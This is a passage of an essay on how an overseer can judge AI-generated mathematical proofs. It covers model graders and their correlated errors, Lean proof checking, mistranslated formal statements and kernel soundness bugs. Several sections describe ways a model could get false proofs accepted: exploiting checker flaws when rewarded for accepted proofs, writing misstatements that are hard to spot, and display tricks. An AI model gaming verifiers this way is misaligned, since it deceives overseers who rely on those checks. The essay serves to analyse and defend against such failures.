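How accurately models grade proofs varies a great deal with the setting. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), GPT-5 judged 89% of proofs correctly, compared with 90% for human graders. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to six olympiad problems and had experts and models grade them from 0 to 7. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two experts agreed at 0.76. Without a reference solution, no model agreed with the experts above 0.53. An overseer judging a new theorem has no reference solution either.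 For research-level lemmas, *LemmaBench* (2026) reports that experts accepted only 67–83% of the proofs a model judge had accepted.

Graders can also too readily accept the statement they are given as true. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), nearly every leading AI judge gave 0.9 out of 1 to an invented proof of a false statement.

Making the critic write more may help. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested critics on 21 expert-checked proofs from the First Proof problems. A model that graded each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten flawed ones. The two it missed made false claims, in a rigorous style, about mathematics the model had not learned well. Sun then had an agent expand every step in detail and give a source for each outside result. The agent rejected all ten flawed proofs, but also three of the eleven sound ones, because it had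 not learned conventions that experts in the field take for granted. With only ten flawed proofs, the true rate of missed flaws could be as high as 26%.

### Graders that share mistakes

Adding more graders helps less than one would hope. Kong and colleagues trained a verifier that accepted 23% of flawed proofs in a single pass and still accepted 15% when eight passes had to agree. If the passes had made independent mistakes, all eight would have accepted only about one flawed proof in 128,000. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, even though the test set had only 94 proofs.

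Using models from different makers is better. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave 1,000 human-graded olympiad proofs, with reference solutions, to inexpensive models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google. Individually, the models passed about 18%, 10% and 28% of the proofs that humans had failed. All three passed the same 45 of these proofs, or about 7%, compared with about three expected if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because any grader is more likely to pass a nearly correct proof. Even so, humans had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three models passed.

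Studies of other tasks find the same pattern. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of c, the panel is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)c) independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

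*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. An overseer should therefore prefer a critic from a different developer than the model that wrote the proof, but should not assume their errors are independent.

### When a critic finds nothing

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using one model to attack another's economic theory, warns that a claim is not certified just because a verifier fails to break it. How much that failure should raise the overseer's credence depends on how often the verifier would have found a flaw if there were one.

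Suppose the overseer reads every step the critic objects to and dismisses mistaken objections. A sound proof then always passes, and a flawed one passes only if the critic misses the flaw. When the critic finds no flaw, the overseer should divide the odds that the proof is correct by the critic's miss rate. The table starts from a credence of 0.4, the earlier estimate for a 200-page proof.

| Search that finds no flaw | Share of flawed proofs it misses | Credence afterwards |
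|---|---|---|
| Ten random steps out of 1,000 | 99% | 0.40 |
| A critic as good as GPT-5.5 at explaining flaws | 45% | 0.60 |
| A critic that misses one flawed proof in 20 | 5% | 0.93 |
| A critic that misses one flawed proof in 150 | 0.7% | 0.99 |

The 45% comes from proofs much shorter than 200 pages, so the miss rate for a long proof may well be higher. If a first critic finds nothing, a second is useful only to the extent that it catches errors the first missed. In Kong and colleagues' test, seven more passes caught only about a third of the flawed proofs that a single pass had accepted.

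The overseer can also ask the critic how likely it is that the argument contains an error, as in prover-estimator debate. Someone in Lucas's position would not identify a specific flaw but would report a high probability that one exists. If the critic's past probabilities have been accurate, the overseer should lower its credence even though it has no particular step to check.

The overseer can measure the miss rate by planting errors in proofs of similar length and counting how many the critic misses. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and much easier than the flaw in an obfuscated argument. The test also needs many planted errors. If the critic finds all of 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. At that rate, its failure to find an error in a new proof would raise a credence of 0.4 only to 0.83. To support a credence of 0.99, the critic would have to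 find about 450 planted errors in a row.

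## Machine-checked proofs and the doubt that remains

A critic can miss the one bad step in a long proof. A program that checks formal proofs examines every step, so an overseer with a formal proof doesn't need to plant hundreds of errors to learn how often the checker misses one. The overseer still has to ask whether the program works, and whether the statement it checked is the one the model claimed to have proved.

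### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the one most mathematicians use. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes how much easier formal proofs have become to produce. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took about 20 person-years of work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days and is 13 million lines long.

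In Lean, every expression has a type. A statement is a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair consisting of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, Lean works out the expression's type and checks that it matches the statement.

The kernel is the small program inside Lean that makes this comparison. The rest of Lean helps people and models write proofs. Mistakes in that part don't endanger the result, because the kernel should reject any bad expression that reaches it. The overseer therefore doesn't have to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

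Every proof rests on axioms. Lean has three standard ones: the axiom of choice, a rule that treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, and a rule for treating related objects as equal. Authors can add more, so someone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then prove it in one line. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof. Extra assumptions can be legitimate, like the geometric facts assumed in some certificates for the 87 open problems discussed earlier, but the overseer needs to know about them.

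A tool called Comparator automates part of this. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies a challenge file with the theorem, a solution file with the proof, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator can also run the proof through nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language.

### What comes with "checked in Lean"

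DeMillo and Lipton note that OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026, covered seventeen branches of mathematics. The models averaged three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts. About 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, who has long promoted Lean, explains how to read such code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He rejects both the view that Lean code guarantees a paper is correct and the view that it means little because models cheat. He recommends a series of tests. Nobody had yet run them systematically on the October release, though he had no reason to expect failures.

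The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code. This is only weak evidence in favor of the papers that do have it, because the three withdrawals came from the same error and more than half of all the papers lacked Lean code.

Buzzard first asks whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. For about 38 of the 290 theorems released with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result, and Buzzard's impression is that it published some formalizations before they were finished. An overseer who knows only that one of these theorems has Lean code should therefore have at most 0.87 credence that the code proves the main result.

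Even code that seems to state the right theorem can get it wrong. Buzzard gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. Setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, but it can't have a valid proof, so anyone who tried to prove it would discover the mistake. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 fixes it.

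A mistake that makes a formal statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof is still accepted. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made such a mistake on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the exact equation with a condition on a difference. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 6 − 20 equals 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for 20 and for every other even number from 6 up. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement is true. In a test of 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 gave the correct sum only for 6.

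The overseer next needs to know whether the code compiles. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also advises running such code in isolation, since it could in theory delete the user's files.

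The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists two further checks for problems that a successful build can hide. One is whether the build includes the file with the main theorem, since Lean can't find errors in a file it never processes. The other is whether the proof uses only the standard axioms. A computer can settle all of these questions except whether the statement is the right one. MIT's *Lecture 14* (2026) calls the danger of getting the statement wrong "specification risk" and leaves checking for it to humans.

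### Reading the statement

The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, but it includes every definition it relies on. Experts have carefully reviewed the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. When Mathlib lacks a definition, somebody has to write it. One draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines that are not in Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

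He thinks the strongest evidence for Axiom's definitions is that the theorem turned out to be provable. This is good evidence against some errors. If a definition left out one of the groups, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false. But if a definition were loose enough to let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the proof would not expose the mistake.

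For a hard problem, success can even count against the statement. In the earlier example, the overseer gave 0.8 to the translation of a conjecture being faithful, and kept that credence after the checker accepted the proof. That is right only if faithful and unfaithful translations are equally likely to end in an accepted proof. Suppose half of the unfaithful translations are trivially provable and the other half are false. If the model solves problems of this kind 9% of the time, the possibilities that lead to an accepted proof are:

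- The translation is faithful and the model proves it: 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.072
- The translation is unfaithful and easy to prove: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

The overseer's credence that the translation is faithful falls to 0.072 / 0.172, or about 0.42. The drop is realistic, since most valid answers in the Erdős study from December 2025 solved problems Erdős had not meant to pose.

Credence in a faithful translation is higher when the overseer already has reason to expect a real proof. If the overseer gives 0.6 to the 200-page argument being valid, and a valid argument would always lead to a formal proof, the first product becomes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the credence is 0.48 / 0.58, or 0.83. If a careful reader who passes every faithful statement and rejects nine in ten unfaithful ones then passes this statement, the credence rises to 0.48 / 0.49, or 0.98.

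That reading should include trying small cases. Putting zeros into Buzzard's statement refutes it, and the error in Karazoupis's statement shows at 20, where 3 + 3 is plainly the wrong sum.

### A proved theorem and an unchecked paper

An overseer may also want to rely on the written argument, for example to reuse the method on page 140. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that a Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written argument is correct. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The written proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model found the correct factors and returned a valid Lean proof.

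This happens because a model usually revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean does not compare the code with the paper. If the paper contains an error, the model can succeed only by finding a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues mainly examine OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time. OpenAI described the accompanying Lean code as formalizing the results in its paper, but they found mismatches between the two. A lemma in the paper controls the derivatives of one function using four extra derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. Later, the paper and the code bound a pressure term with different formulas, derived by different methods.

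Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The disagreement is about what the code certifies. An overseer can rely on Lean for the theorem, but has to check the relevant part of the paper before using the lemma with four derivatives, since Lean has verified only the version with five.

The formal proof adds a little support for the written one. In the earlier example, the overseer's credence was 0.6 that the 200-page argument was valid and 0.96 that the conjecture was true. If an unrelated formal proof then makes the conjecture certain, the credence in the argument rises to 0.6 / 0.96, or about 0.63. The increase is small because the overseer already expected the conjecture to be true even if the argument failed.

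### Can a program guarantee the translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. For example, a textbook might pick a polynomial and define n as the smallest natural number for which the polynomial has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an n exists.

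For polynomials with at least nine other variables, no program can decide in every case whether n exists, even with an oracle for the halting problem, which reports whether any given program ever stops. More elaborate definitions make the question harder, without limit. So no translator can always give either a faithful translation or a correct refusal.

A translator that keeps trying until Lean accepts something will not detect the problem. For example, the polynomial x + y − n has the solution x = n, y = 0 for every n, so the textbook's n does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. The code then sets n to 0 and r to 1, and the proof compiles.

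The theorem rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but it gives no error rate for the texts people actually write, so the overseer still needs evidence about how often translations go wrong in practice. People can still translate a particular statement correctly, just as they can prove that a particular program halts even though the halting problem is undecidable. A translator can also answer "unsure", or add the condition "if n exists" and leave the reader to judge it.

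Some of that evidence is discouraging. In May 2026 a group at Meta reported translating large parts of 26 textbooks into Lean, using other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Hales lists the project among the year's milestones. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users, one of whom examined a book for which Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements had been formalized. That user could not find one formalized statement without a fatal error.

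Back-translation is one way to look for such errors. A second model, without access to the original claim, translates the formal statement into ordinary language, and the overseer compares the result with the claim. The earlier loose version of "2^67 − 1 is composite" would be translated as "2^67 − 1 is the product of two whole numbers", and a reader could notice that this allows 1 as a factor. But the second model might infer the intended meaning and output "2^67 − 1 is composite", which would hide the mistake.

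Bastounis and colleagues object that back-translation only moves the problem, because someone still has to check that the new text matches both the code and the original. They are right if the aim is a guarantee, but back-translation can still help as an imperfect test, especially for a short statement. The overseer can measure how well it works by altering some formal statements and counting how many of the changes appear in the back-translation.

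### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Even a faithful statement is no help if the kernel accepts an invalid proof, as Lean's did in July 2026. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance and without any use of "sorry". The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1.

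Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, a statement from which everything else follows. As de Moura recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. Lean lets users define new data types and nest one inside another. For some nested definitions, the kernel dropped unused parameters without checking them. An invalid expression hidden in one of those parameters could lead the kernel to accept anything.

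The disproof had also passed nanoda, a kernel that did check the dropped parameters. But the copy used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that let it accept the hidden expression. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and it was fixed before the Lean bug came to light. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Comparator offered no protection by itself, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*.

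Lawrence Paulson, who helped build the rival proof assistant Isabelle, which has had bugs of its own, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel does too much. Systems such as HOL Light start from a few simple principles and derive recursive definitions and data types from them outside the kernel, so a mistake there can't make a false theorem provable. Lean's kernel handles nested data types itself, and the bug was in that code. Paulson also wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an invalid proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted.

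Such cases appeared within days. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of those that de Moura described on August 1. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* reports another bug, in how the kernel recognized statements, and nanoda accepted that bogus proof too, so two programs by different authors can share a mistake. People and models built these invalid proofs to expose bugs, so they are not examples of a second checker catching an error in ordinary work.

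### Several kernels and a proof about one of them

Hales addresses a more basic worry, that Lean's logic might be contradictory. That logic is a form of type theory, which, like modern set theory, was developed in response to the paradoxes that Bertrand Russell found in 1901. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate each theory into the other, provided the set theory also includes some very large infinite sets. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore mean a contradiction in a slightly strengthened version of the set theory that mathematicians already use. The Collatz bug, by contrast, was a programming mistake that left the logic intact.

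De Moura relies on several different kernels to guard against programming mistakes. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean has come with four extra kernels since October, and that one command runs a proof through all of them. One, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, meaning that whatever it accepts is true in a certain model within set theory. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. Con-leche takes about 100 seconds to check all of Mathlib.

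A correct algorithm can still give wrong answers if the compiler or underlying software is faulty. One bug fixed in August could corrupt the official kernel's memory on machines with at least 18 gigabytes free. De Moura's colleague Joachim Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to share the same fault, so a proof that passes both versions is much safer than one that passes either alone.

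This argument is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, and an undiscovered bug in that kernel could have let an invalid proof through. For this to happen by accident, though, the proof would have to trigger the bug, and con-leche would also have to contain a mistake that the proof should have exposed. Together with the other kernels, this seems a good case for trusting Lean to catch honest errors.

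### Honest errors and a search for flaws

The Collatz bug was almost impossible to trigger by accident. Lean's front end would have rejected the invalid expression, so someone had to write code that sent the definition directly to the kernel. A person or model that simply makes a mistake in a proof has no reason to do this, and the kernel will almost certainly reject the mistake.

If each of two kernels had a 1 in 10,000 chance of accepting a particular faulty proof, and the chances were independent, both would accept it with probability 1 in 100 million. This calculation fails when a model searches for flaws, because the model can try proof after proof until one passes both kernels, as the Collatz file did. The model may do this without trying to cheat. If it is rewarded for every proof that Lean accepts, it will come to favor whatever gets proofs accepted, and a proof of a false statement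 can be accepted only through a flaw in the checker.

An overseer should be more suspicious of a machine-checked proof when its result is surprising. Suppose the overseer gives a probability of 0.01 to the Collatz conjecture being false, and 0.01 to a model finding a real disproof if it is. The probability of a real disproof is then 0.0001. If the model has a 0.001 chance of getting a fake disproof accepted by exploiting a flaw in the checkers, an accepted disproof is about ten times as likely to be fake as real. The overseer should then have a credence of about 0.09 that the disproof is real, and ask for more checks.

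Some flaws can be exploited only by code that runs in the same process as the kernel. *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol a few days before the Collatz file appeared. Comparator blocks attacks that rely on such flaws. Other attacks still work when the proof is exported and checked separately, as the Lean Language Reference warns, and only a different kernel can catch them.

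Flaws outside the kernel can also mislead someone who looks only at the screen. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026), a security researcher exploits a fault in how Lean splits up text to make a few nonsensical lines look like a checked proof of the theorem. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet on whether a flawed proof of a significant result will pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. Both sides agree that such a success would be a sign of serious misalignment, and that Lean was not designed to keep out malicious agents.

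### Adding up the doubt

Once a proof passes, the claim is true if the formal statement is faithful, the build is complete, the kernels work and the axioms are consistent. The probability that the claim is false is therefore at most the sum of the separate probabilities that these conditions fail. The overseer can use this limit even if the failures are related.

The table applies this to the 200-page proof, supposing the model has now produced a complete formal version, an expert has read the statement, and the overseer has run Comparator and several current kernels. Each figure is an illustrative probability of a failure given that the proof passed. The 0.02 comes from the earlier calculation for a reader who catches nine in ten unfaithful statements. If the model looks for misstatements that are hard to spot, the reader might catch only seven in ten, which gives 0.06.

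| What could be wrong | Honest errors only | Model searches for flaws |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement differs from the claim | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| The build omits something or adds an axiom | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Every kernel accepts an invalid proof | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| The axioms are inconsistent | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Upper bound on the total | 0.021 | 0.066 |

The statement accounts for 97% of the total in the first case and 91% in the second. The kernel matters more if the overseer is careless. An overseer who ran a single outdated kernel on the work of a model that searches for flaws might put the kernel's entry at 0.1, which would make it the largest in the table.

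These totals are upper bounds on the chance that the certificate fails to support the claim, but the claim could be true even if the certificate fails. If the conjecture would be true nine times out of ten anyway, as in the earlier example, the doubt about it in the first case falls to about 0.002. The doubt should fall by a smaller factor in the second case, because a model is most likely to need a trick when the claim is false.

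The size of the largest entry depends on how much there is to read. For "2^67 − 1 is composite", the statement fits on one line and the entry is close to zero. For the classification of finite simple groups, if each of the 5,600 lines had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the meaning, the total could reach 0.056. An overseer needs a fairly long record to support a figure of 0.02 from experience. If experts re-examined 150 statements that had passed the same reading and found them all faithful, the true error rate could still be as high as 2%.

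Extra checking of the statement therefore helps most. In the first case, removing all doubt about the build, the kernels and the axioms would lower the total only from 0.021 to 0.020. A second reader who caught half of the misstatements the first missed would lower it to 0.011.
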